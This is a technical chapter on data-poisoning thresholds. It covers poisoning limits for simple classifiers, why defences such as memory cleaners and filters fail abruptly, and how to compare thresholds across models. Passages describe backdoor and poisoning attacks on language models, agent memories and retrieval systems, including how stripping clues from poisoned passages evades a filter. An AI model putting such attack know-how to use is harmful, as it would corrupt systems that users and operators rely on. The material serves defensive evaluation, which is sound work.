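The gradient of a model's loss shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training settles where the average gradient over all the data is zero. Lu and colleagues asked which harmful weights an attacker can make training settle on. Clean data normally have a non-zero gradient at those weights, so the attacker needs poison whose gradient cancels it. If w is the harmful set of weights, g(μ) and g(ν) are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned data at w, and ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, the condition is

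$$g(\mu)+\varepsilon\,g(\nu)=0.$$

Logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, puts a ceiling on how much each poisoned item can contribute. For an item with features x and label y (1 or −1), let t = y⟨w, x⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model classifies the item correctly if t is positive, and more confidently the larger t is. The item's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and its gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵗ). Taking the product of the cancellation condition with w gives

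$$\langle w,g(\mu)\rangle=\varepsilon\times\text{average over the poison of }\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the clean data push the harmful weights towards zero, and the poison has to push back equally hard. An item that the harmful model gets wrong has a negative t and pushes the wrong way. An item that it gets right with great confidence has almost no gradient. The most useful item is in between, at t ≈ 1.28, where the harmful model gives the item's label a probability of 78%. There the fraction reaches its maximum of about 0.28. This number is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function: it is the solution of ueᵘ = 1/e. The attacker therefore needs

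$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{\langle w,g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)}.$$

If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is 0.014, τ is 0.014/0.28, or 5%. With 10,000 clean items, the attacker needs about 500 poisoned ones, and no set of 400 can succeed, however they are designed. If the product is zero or negative, the clean data provide no resistance, and any positive amount of poison can work. When the attacker can choose any feature values, poisoning at τ is sufficient as well as necessary. When features have limits, as pixel values do, the attacker may need more.

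Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its loss is ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)² and its gradient is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, which grows without limit as the error grows. Suppose a model has one weight, and 1,000 clean items have an average gradient of 3 at the attacker's chosen weight. One poisoned item with x = 1 and y = w + 3,000 has a gradient of −3,000, which cancels their total. A single extreme value can distort a mean in a similar way, but here the attacker can choose exactly where the model ends up. In a test on artificial data, Lu and colleagues' attack reached its target with every amount of poison they tried, placing the poisoned points further from the clean ones when it used less poison.

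### How well the limit predicts experiments

The theory works best for logistic regression on small problems. On an artificial dataset of 200 points, Lu and colleagues could reduce accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the poison reached the target model's τ. The gradient remaining after the attack, a continuous measure, also showed a clear transition at that point.

They also compared τ with the amount of poison that an earlier attack needed to get close to three target models for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart:

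| Error rate of the target model | τ | Poison the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| 15% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The attack needed slightly less than τ because it stopped near the target weights, whereas τ applies to reaching them exactly.

On larger problems, the damage came much earlier. The conference version of the work, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compares the accuracy lost at several amounts of poison with the loss in the target model itself. All the poison levels are relative to the clean data:

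| Data and model | τ | Points lost, 3% poison | 10% | 100% | At τ | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

With 10% poison, logistic regression on MNIST had already lost 90% as much accuracy as the target model, although τ was more than ten times that poison level. None of the rows shows a jump at τ. These values of τ come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the proven multi-class limit did. That limit is about a quarter of the two-class value for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet.

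A deeper reason τ can't serve as a threshold for damage is that it can change while the model's answers stay the same. Halving all of a linear classifier's weights changes none of its answers, but makes it less confident and lowers τ. For logistic regression on MNIST, τ fell from 115% to 54%, and the loss of accuracy at 3% poison rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points. As the weights approach zero, so does τ. An attacker who wants wrong answers, regardless of confidence, can therefore aim for a very unconfident model. If nothing restricts the features of the poisoned items, τ has no positive lower limit, although the items have to become more and more extreme.

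Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that damage can jump when the poison has to stay within a range. In their simplest case, each item has one feature, whose values are normally distributed within each of two classes. The classifier picks a cut-off and which side of it to label as positive.

Suppose the class averages are −1 and 1, both standard deviations are 1, and poison must lie between −9 and 9. The attacker places items labelled positive at −9 and items labelled negative at 9. Under the hinge loss, which penalises wrong and barely correct answers, the two directions compare as follows:

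| Direction | Average loss on clean items | Average loss on poison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 10 |
| Reversed | 2.01 | 0 |

Training reverses the classifier once 0.40 + 10ε exceeds 2.01, which happens at ε = 16.1%. Just below that point, the best attack raises the error only from 15.9% to 17.9%, but just above it the error is 84.1%.

The poison level at which an attack starts to succeed can also vary so much between targets that the average success rate changes smoothly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers to get single test images misclassified. With 1% poison, 59% of the attacks on 100 aeroplane images succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. For dog images that clean models had classified most reliably during training, the average success rate fell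 from 96% at 1% poison to 74% at 0.5% and 26% at 0.1%. That gradual decline is consistent with each image having its own sharp threshold.

They also calculated τ for each image and each wrong class. For eight of the ten true classes, average τ was higher for the hardest wrong class to induce than for the easiest. The values varied widely between images, so τ is better for ranking targets than for predicting the ratio at which an attack on one image will work.

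A tester can check for a limit in the learning problem by turning the defence off, calculating τ for a particular harmful model, and attacking with poison levels just below and just above τ. If the undefended curve has no step, this kind of limit can't explain a step in the defended curve. If it has a step at τ, a filter that catches a fixed share s of the poison should move the step to τ/(1 − s). For example, if τ is 5%, catching 80% of the poison should move the step to 25%. None of this applies to *MemAudit*, because planting notes in an agent's memory doesn't train the model.

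### Poison as the local majority

An agent that reads five notes may follow whichever version of the facts most of them support. If the search step picked notes at random from a large store, the chance of retrieving at least three poisoned ones would be

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\rho^{j}(1-\rho)^{5-j}.$$

| Poisoned notes retrieved | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
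| At least three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 50% |
| At least one of five | 41% | 67% | 76% | 97% |

Neither row jumps between ρ = 0.20 and ρ = 0.25, so random retrieval alone can't explain *MemAudit*'s results. Retrieving more notes makes the majority curve steeper, but the steep part lies above that range. With 25 notes, the chance of a poisoned majority is 0.3% at ρ = 0.25 and 85% at ρ = 0.60.

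Real search steps look for notes similar to the query, so attackers can write notes to match. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested this on a language model that looks up policy rules. A single planted rule, 1.6% of the knowledge base, reached about 85% of prompts. If the system had picked five rules at random, that rule would have reached only 8%. The average number of poisoned rules per prompt rose to 2.65 at about 7.7% poison, then levelled off because poisoned rules already took up most of the available places. The two poison levels fit a knowledge base of 60 genuine rules with one and then five planted ones.

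Targeted retrieval can therefore cause a rise at a much lower ratio. But it doesn't explain why *MemAudit* did so well at 0.20 and so badly at 0.25, since those poisoned notes were probably already easy to retrieve at 0.20. The sudden change more likely happens in the cleaner's ranking of the notes.

*MemAudit*'s graph gives a note a high anomaly score when the note contradicts similar notes. Suppose a share q of the notes on one subject is poisoned, and every poisoned note contradicts every genuine one. A poisoned note's score is then proportional to 1 − q, and a genuine note's to q. When q passes one half, every genuine note on that subject scores higher than every poisoned one. A cleaner that deletes the highest-scoring notes therefore switches abruptly from deleting poisoned notes to deleting genuine ones.

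This can happen while poison is still a small part of the whole store. If a store has 60 genuine notes, 17 of them on the attacked subject, adding 15 poisoned notes gives ρ = 0.20 and a local share of 47%. Adding 20 gives ρ = 0.25 and a local share of 54%, so a small increase in ρ would reverse the ranking.

*MemAudit*'s results for a simpler filter complicate this explanation. The filter deletes notes that contradict their nearest neighbours. At ρ = 0.20, it left the attack success rate at 58%, 58% and 77% on the three models, which was on average no better than before cleaning. Contradiction between neighbours was therefore already a poor indicator of poison at a ratio where the full method passed. The full method's failure at 0.25 may owe more to its one-at-a-time replays. These replays score only the memories retrieved in each harmful event, so a poisoned note ranked sixth gets no replay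 score for that event.

To test for a local majority, the tester should hold the number of poisoned notes fixed and add genuine notes on the attacked subject. In the example with 20 poisoned notes, adding four genuine notes would bring the local share below one half and should restore the defence, while adding four notes on another subject should make no difference. The tester can check the replays separately by removing retrieved poisoned notes in pairs and larger groups. If removing a single note has no effect but removing a group prevents the harm, the poisoned notes are redundant.

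### A fixed number of deletions

A defence can also fail because it isn't allowed to delete enough. Take a store of 100 items and a cleaner that always deletes 20. Even if it ranks every poisoned item above every genuine one, the results are:

| Poisoned items | Poison left | Genuine items deleted | Poisoned share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 | 1 | 0 | 1.3% |
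| 25 | 5 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 37.5% |

The amount of poison left grows steadily after 20, but the attack's success rate may not. If the search step reliably finds whichever poisoned item is left, a single item can raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

Some rules contain a limit on deletions without stating one. Tan and colleagues mention, as one way to identify anomalies, flagging a note when its graph score is more than two standard deviations above the average. Suppose a perfect detector gives every poisoned note a score of 1 and every genuine note a score of 0. The average score is ρ, the standard deviation is √(ρ(1 − ρ)), and the cut-off is

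$$\rho+2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

| ρ | Cut-off | Poisoned notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | all |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | all |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | borderline |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | none |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | none |

More poison raises both the average and the standard deviation of the scores, until even a perfect detector flags nothing. Other sets of scores have the same problem, because Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that at most 20% of any set of numbers can be two or more standard deviations above its average.

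*MemAudit*'s thresholds on both tasks are close to what the two-deviation rule would produce. This may be a coincidence, because the published algorithm deletes the notes ranked highest on a combined score and doesn't require that rule. Recording how many notes the cleaner deletes at each ratio would be an easy way to check.

Many filters for training data assume that a certain fraction of the data is poisoned, which limits how much poison they can remove. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that most of the regression defences they review assume the defender knows this fraction. If the real fraction is higher than assumed, poison stays in the data, and if it is lower, the filter removes genuine items.

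Knowing the right number doesn't guarantee success. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* reports tests of SEVER, the filter for points with unusual influence, on MNIST. SEVER removed as many points as the attacker had added:

| Poison relative to clean data | Points lost, filter off | Points lost, filter on | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 44% |
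| 10% | 63.8 | 59.8 | 6% |
| 100% | 67.0 | 65.0 | 3% |

These figures are for logistic regression. The filter removed the right number of points at every level, so it must have been removing genuine points in place of poisoned ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a breaking point at which a filter's reference for normal data is "too poisoned to be useful". They use it to explain why TRIM fails from around 24% poison. TRIM keeps the points with the smallest errors, but as poison pulls the fitted model towards it, the poisoned points' errors shrink and the genuine points' errors grow, until the genuine points have the larger errors. They present this explanation as a hypothesis that needs more work.

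A small example shows how abruptly a defence can fail. A filter calculates the average of 200 numbers and discards those furthest from it. Half the genuine numbers are −4, half are 4, and all the poisoned ones are 5. The filter is given the number of poisoned values.

- With 10 poisoned numbers (5%), the average is 0.25. The poison is 4.75 away and the nearest rival, −4, is 4.25 away, so the filter discards exactly the poison.
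- With 30 poisoned numbers (15%), the average is 0.75. The poison is now 4.25 away and −4 is 4.75 away, so the filter discards 30 genuine numbers and keeps all the poison. The average of what remains is 1.59, more than twice as far from the true value of zero as it was without the filter.

The change happens at 10% poison, where both distances are 4.5. Real data are more spread out, which would make the change less abrupt.

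A tester can separate the two causes by repeating the levels around the failure with the number of deletions set to the true number of poisoned items. If the defence then passes, it had run out of deletions. If it still fails, the tester should give it a reference built from trusted clean data. If it then recovers, that suggests the old reference was the problem. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, DUTI, a defence with a small trusted set, generally performed well at high ratios, although it did poorly on the Boston house-price data.

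### A yes-or-no score

*MemAudit*'s harm scores have only two values, so a shopping agent that reaches the attacker's product page but doesn't buy gets the same score as one that was never affected.

Such a score can turn a gradual change into a steep one. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row to go the attacker's way, each with the same independent probability:

| Chance of each step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
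|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of all ten | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The attack still looks weak while each step's chance of success rises from 50% to 80%. Most of the increase in the attack's measured success comes as that chance rises from 80% to 99%.

The Gaussian example contains an even sharper case. Suya and colleagues allowed their classifier only two weights, 1 and −1. If it can have any weight, and the attacker again puts equal numbers of poisoned items at −9 and 9, training gives these results:

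| Poison relative to clean data | Trained weight | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.43 | 15.9% |
| 1.1% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 6.7% | 0.50 | 15.9% |
| 10.3% | 0.33 | 15.9% |
| just above 11.1% | negative | 84.1% |

Here the error depends only on the sign of the weight, so it stays the same until the sign changes and the classifier's predictions reverse. The size of the weight sets how confident the classifier is, and it has been shrinking since the first poisoned items were added. A tester who recorded average confidence would have seen the attack working long before the error changed.

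Researchers have had a similar argument about language models, because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On arithmetic problems, for example, a model got credit only when its whole answer was right. When the researchers instead measured how far the answers were from the correct ones, the improvement looked gradual. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, disagreed in part. They found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores.

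Given both findings, a tester can check a sweep by scoring the saved runs again on a continuous scale. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can use the probability the model gives the attacker's answers. For shopping, the tester can count the required steps the agent completed. If the new score rises steadily through the levels that the defence passed, the sudden failure came from the scoring. If the new score also jumps, something in the system probably changed.

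A sudden jump in failures can still matter to the operator even if it appears only because the score is yes-or-no. A customer who receives the wrong toothbrush doesn't care that the agent's preference for it had been growing gradually, and a completed purchase may well be the right definition of failure. The continuous score is useful mainly as an early warning and for comparing contamination levels at which the yes-or-no score is always zero.

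### Test levels too far apart

A defence that fails gradually appears to fail suddenly if the sweep has no measurements in the range where it declines. *MemAudit*'s question-answering sweep, for example, has none at contamination ratios between 0.20 and 0.25 or between 0.25 and 0.50.

A smooth curve fits the question-answering results surprisingly well. If each figure comes from ten questions, the three models together had no successful attacks out of 30 at ρ = 0.20 and 17 out of 30 at ρ = 0.25. Treating these as independent trials, the true rate could have been nearly 10% at 0.20 and as low as 37% at 0.25. The same kind of curve as in the invented image-filter sweep, now with a midpoint m of 0.268 and a steepness k of 7.5, passes through both of those values:

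| ρ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the curve | 0.1% | 10% | 37% | 70% | 90% | 99% |

On this curve, the defence fails gradually between about 0.20 and 0.36. The curve is barely consistent with the results, and a sharper rise fits them better. But the results are too sparse to rule out this gradual curve, so they don't establish that the defence has a critical point. The evidence is also weaker than 30 independent trials would provide, because the three models answered similar questions about the same kind of attack.

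The obvious test is to add levels inside the bracket, but the tester should look at single runs as well as averages. Suppose the average success rate of the attack at ρ = 0.225 is 50%. If the attack succeeds on about half the questions in every store, the defence is partly working. If it succeeds on every question in half the stores and on none in the others, each store may have its own sharp threshold, with the average smooth only because those thresholds differ. The average curve would look gradual in both cases.

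### Finding the cause

Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, a cleaner may run out of deletions at the same ratio at which poison becomes a local majority, and a yes-or-no score would make the combined effect look sharper. The tester should therefore start with the checks that need no new runs. The tester can rescore saved runs if the logs include probabilities or intermediate steps, and can count deletions from the cleaner's log. Testing more contamination levels or changing the defence takes more computation, especially when each run involves training a model.

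| Explanation | What it predicts | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the learning problem | The undefended attack has a step too, near a ratio that the tester can calculate for a given harmful model | Turn the defence off and attack just below and just above τ |
| Local majority | The step depends on the poisoned share of notes on the attacked subject, not of the whole store | Keep the poison fixed and add genuine notes, first on that subject and then on others |
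| Fixed number of deletions | Failure starts when poisoned items outnumber deletions, and the step moves when the limit does | Repeat the failed level with as many deletions as there are poisoned items |
| Poisoned reference for normal data | The defence fails even with the right number of deletions, and starts to remove genuine items | Supply a reference built from trusted clean data |
| Yes-or-no score | A continuous score changes steadily at levels where the original score stays at zero | Score the saved runs again by probability, confidence or steps completed |
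| Test levels too far apart | New levels give intermediate success rates, including within single runs | Add levels inside the bracket, repeat each one and plot every run |

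## Comparing thresholds across models and benchmarks

A threshold found on one model and one dataset may not apply to others. In wider comparisons, the threshold varies a great deal with the dataset, the network and even the training settings. The memory cleaner in *MemAudit* did fail at similar contamination ratios on two tasks and with three language models, but those tests had most of their parts in common.

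### What agreement shows

On question answering, *MemAudit* failed somewhere between ρ = 0.20 and 0.25, and on shopping somewhere between 0.15 and 0.24. A single threshold of 0.22 would fit both tasks, but so would thresholds of 0.24 for question answering and 0.16 for shopping. The question-answering threshold could be anywhere from 0.04 lower than the shopping threshold to 0.10 higher, so these results are too imprecise to tell whether the two differ. To show that they are within 0.02 of each other, the tester would need brackets for the two tasks whose widths add up to no more than 0.04, compared with 0.14 now.

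The three models also passed and failed at the same levels, but with so few levels tested, models with different thresholds could easily do so. Models with thresholds of 0.205, 0.22 and 0.245, for example, would all pass at 0.20 and fail at 0.25. The attack and the cleaner were also the same for all three, and two of the models come from one developer. Part of the cleaner's ranking comes from a separate language-inference model, which is the same whichever model runs the agent, so a weakness in it would affect all three results.

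Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Three language models with this correlation provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for test images that share a trained model. This figure is only an illustration, because forecasting errors may not correlate in the same way as vulnerability to poisoned memories. The agreement still makes it unlikely that the failure is specific to one model. Showing that the limit is general would require a different attack and a different memory design, preferably tested by another team.

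### Datasets and networks

Abad and colleagues ran their defences with default settings on three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. These are some of the results with 20% poison, averaged over attacks and networks:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 9.1% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| NAD | 62.1% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
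| Trap and Replace | 48.4% | 17.5% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| BadExpert | 80.1% | 98.7% | 76.7% | 68.8% |

Suppose a defence fails when ASR exceeds 20% or when clean accuracy is more than 10 points below that of an undefended clean model. Meta-Sift then fails on CIFAR-100 even with no poison, because its clean accuracy was 12.6%, but passes at every tested ratio on ImageNet. NAD was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but left a useless model on ImageNet. A harder dataset is therefore not always harder for the defence, and a threshold measured on one dataset is weak evidence of the threshold on another.

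The network can matter as much. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace held the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Overall attack strength doesn't explain the gap, because without a defence the five attacks averaged 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16. The relative strength of individual attacks may explain some of it, since Blended succeeded about 50% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 99% on ViT-B/16.

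To measure consistency between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment e, they average a defence's ASR over the D datasets to get μₑ, then take the distance of each dataset's ASR from that average. The score is the mean distance over all E experiments:

$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|.$$

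If a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 25% and 85% on the three datasets, the average is 40%, the distances from the average are 30, 15 and 45 points, and the score is 30.

A low score means that a defence performs consistently, but its performance may still be poor. On ResNet-18, undefended BadNets attacks succeeded 99.9%, 97.4% and 79.7% of the time on the three datasets, so a defence that did nothing would score only about 8 points. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet, Trap and Replace had a clean accuracy of 12–15%, and I-BAU had 1–2%. PDB didn't finish its ImageNet runs, so its score presumably covers only the two easier datasets. MADS also compares ASR at fixed ratios, and two datasets can have similar ASRs at most ratios but different thresholds.

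### When the most accurate models are the most fragile

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) compares 11 anomaly detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed. Each detector learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm when a reading is unusual. None has a defence against poisoning, so the results describe the models' own resistance to it.

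The researchers contaminated the training data in three ways. They added random attack records as if they were normal, added the attack records closest to the average normal reading, or added noise to some normal records. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean data, so the highest level for added records was ρ = 9.09%. The score, F1, combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and a perfect detector scores 1.

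| Detector | F1 on clean data | Largest drop | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
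| Cluster-based detector | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The five best detectors on clean data had the five largest drops, and at their worst all five scored below the other six. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the clean data cut the F1 of four of those five by half or more. If a drop of 0.2 counts as failure, those four have thresholds of 1% or less, while the other six detectors pass at every level tested.

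The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training record. Five similar attack records among the supposedly normal ones are enough to make that attack look normal. PCA and the histogram method summarise the whole dataset, so 1% of bad records affects them much less.

The experiment may exaggerate the contrast. For ten of the detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so readings from neighbouring moments of one attack could be divided between the training and test data. These near-copies would hurt the neighbour-based detectors most. The researchers also tuned the detectors unequally. They tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and chose the final ones partly for their performance under contamination, but left most of the other detectors near their default settings. The study is good evidence against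 choosing a model by clean accuracy alone, but with one dataset and three random seeds, it is weak evidence about which types of detector are fragile in general.

### Training settings alone can change the threshold

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* kept the data and the attack the same and searched over ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Its threshold is the resistance point, roughly the contamination ratio at which an easy backdoor works half the time.

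| Dataset | Before tuning | After tuning | Increase | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.004% | 0.010% | 2.5 times | 3.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3 times | 2.8 points |
| CelebA | 0.031% | 0.121% | 3.9 times | 1.4 points |
| FashionMNIST | 0.035% | 0.120% | 3.4 times | 2.2 points |
| RTE | 0.402% | 1.566% | 3.9 times | 1.3 points |

Before tuning, FashionMNIST's threshold was almost six times CIFAR-10's, but after tuning, CIFAR-10's rose to nearly FashionMNIST's original level. If a tester compares two models trained with different recipes, a difference in their thresholds might therefore come from the recipes.

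The resistance points of four other backdoors on CIFAR-10 also rose, by factors of 2.7 to 3.7. Larger gains reduced accuracy much more. Raising the easy backdoor's threshold ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered it by 42.4. The resistant settings also made the model worse at recognising cats after the researchers had removed 90% of the cat images, probably because genuine examples resemble poison when they are rare.

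An attacker who takes part in training may be able to undo some of this. In federated learning, users' own devices train copies of a model and send back the updates. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, point out that malicious users can change their own training settings in response to everyone else's. *Mithridates* assumes that they don't, so its thresholds may be too high for federated learning.

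### Why a percentage from a small model can mislead

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items, the threshold percentage falls as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues found that the threshold was between 100 and 250 poisoned documents for both the smallest and largest language models they trained from scratch. A tester who compared percentages would call the smaller model about 20 times as robust, although the attacker needs to plant just as many documents for either model.

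Suppose a developer sees that 100 poisoned documents, or 0.0014% of the training text, do no harm in the smaller model and accepts the same share in the larger model's training text. That share would be about 2,170 poisoned documents, nearly nine times the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor.

If the number of poisoned items needed to make a defence fail is proportional to Cᵇ, where C is the number of clean items, then the ratio of poisoned to clean items at the threshold is proportional to Cᵇ⁻¹. If a small model fails at a ratio of 1% and a large one has 20 times as much clean data, the large model would fail at about 0.05% for b = 0, 0.14% for b = 0.34 and 1% for b = 1. A developer who doesn't know b should assume that the large model fails at the same number of poisoned items as the small one, rather than the same ratio.

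Counts aren't universal either, since the easy backdoor in *Mithridates* needed about 50 images on ImageNet but only 3 on CIFAR-10.

### Clues in the test poison

Benchmarks also differ in how easy their poison is to recognise. PoisonedRAG is a common attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering. In the attack's released code, every poisoned passage begins with the exact question it targets. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted that question from the passages and changed nothing else. The search step still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share of poison missed by a defensive filter called RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

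In a review of 21 published evaluations, at least 8 used poison that contained the question, and 5 others had a different clue, such as unusual length or repetition. Such clues may explain why a defence has a higher threshold on one benchmark than on another.

A detector's cut-off can cause similar confusion. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean ones. One of their own detectors still scored the poisoned document as more suspicious than the clean one in 95.3% of pairs, but at its chosen cut-off it missed 98.6% of the poison. When the cut-off was reset to wrongly block 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%. Comparing detectors at their own cut-offs therefore mixes how well they rank documents with how many clean documents they wrongly block.

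### A procedure for comparing thresholds

The tester should change only the model or the dataset and keep four other things fixed. The first is the effort behind the attack. Reusing poison designed for one model on another will usually make the second model look more robust, so each model should face an attack designed for it. The second is the number of clean items. If the datasets differ in size, the tester can cut the larger one down for the comparison, then repeat the test at full size to see what the extra data changes.

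The defences must also have the same removal budget, which means the same limit on deletions and cut-offs set so that each defence removes the same share of clean items at ρ = 0.

Finally, the tester needs one failure criterion that covers usefulness as well as ASR. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about building rules. Six of its seven configurations met the criterion for ASR. Some kept poison out of the retrieved documents, while others refused most questions, which lowered clean accuracy by 58 to 74 points. Without a criterion that covers both, the ranking of defences can also change with the task. Entesari and Fazlyab's defence had the lowest harm score at every ratio on sentiment and news topics, but on maths the lowest scores came from two defences whose models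 had barely learned the task.

With these conditions fixed, the tester can list the brackets side by side. If two brackets overlap, the best next step is to run both systems at a ratio inside the overlap, which could be 0.22 for *MemAudit*. If the cleaner clearly passed on one task and failed on the other, the brackets would no longer overlap and the tester could rank the two thresholds.

A ranking can still depend on how much failure the operator tolerates. Suppose a tester trains 20 copies of each of two models at three ratios (the numbers are invented):

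| ρ | Model A failed | Model B failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 3.2% | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

An operator who tolerates failure in 10% of models would prefer B, which had no failures at 1% poison, while one who tolerates 50% would prefer A, whose failure rate stayed below 50% even at 10% poison. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and level. To test for it, the tester fits the same kind of curve as in the invented image-filter sweep, first with one steepness k for both models and then with a separate k for each. Separate values raise the log-likelihood by about 7, and twice that gain, about 14, is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The curves therefore differ in shape, and no single ranking applies.

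When the order of the models is the same at every tolerance of interest, the tester can compare fitted thresholds directly. *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* gives a method from toxicology that works even when the curves have different slopes. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the natural logarithms of two independently estimated thresholds, the 95% interval for their ratio is

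$$\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}.$$

The invented image filter had a threshold of 1.9%, with an interval of 1.4% to 2.4%. If a second filter has a threshold of 3.0%, with an interval of 2.2% to 4.1%, the ratio of the second threshold to the first is 1.6, with an interval of about 1.05 to 2.4. The ratio's interval excludes 1, so the thresholds differ significantly even though their individual intervals overlap slightly.

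For a published ranking, it is safer to call two thresholds different only when their separate intervals don't overlap. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten had the same threshold, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. With many models and few trials of each, the tester can also fit a hierarchical model, which estimates all the success rates together and moves the noisiest ones towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method for ordinary test scores. It reduces false differences but can hide a model that really is unusually fragile.

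### Using a threshold when the real ratio is unknown

Operators rarely know how much of their data is poisoned, so they usually can't check whether they are below the threshold. They can still use the threshold to limit how much any attacker could contribute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest setting quotas for each contributor and taking a larger share of data from trusted sources.

Suppose the invented image filter's lower limit of 1.4% came from a dataset of 50,000 images, where it equals 700 poisoned images. The operator wants to train on 200,000 images. The same percentage would allow 2,800 poisoned images, but the operator should start from 700 unless the tester has shown that the tolerable number grows with the dataset. If clean data strengthens the attack, even 700 may be too many. Dividing 700 by a safety margin of 5 gives a limit of 140. If an attacker could plausibly control 20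 accounts, each account may contribute at most 7 images.

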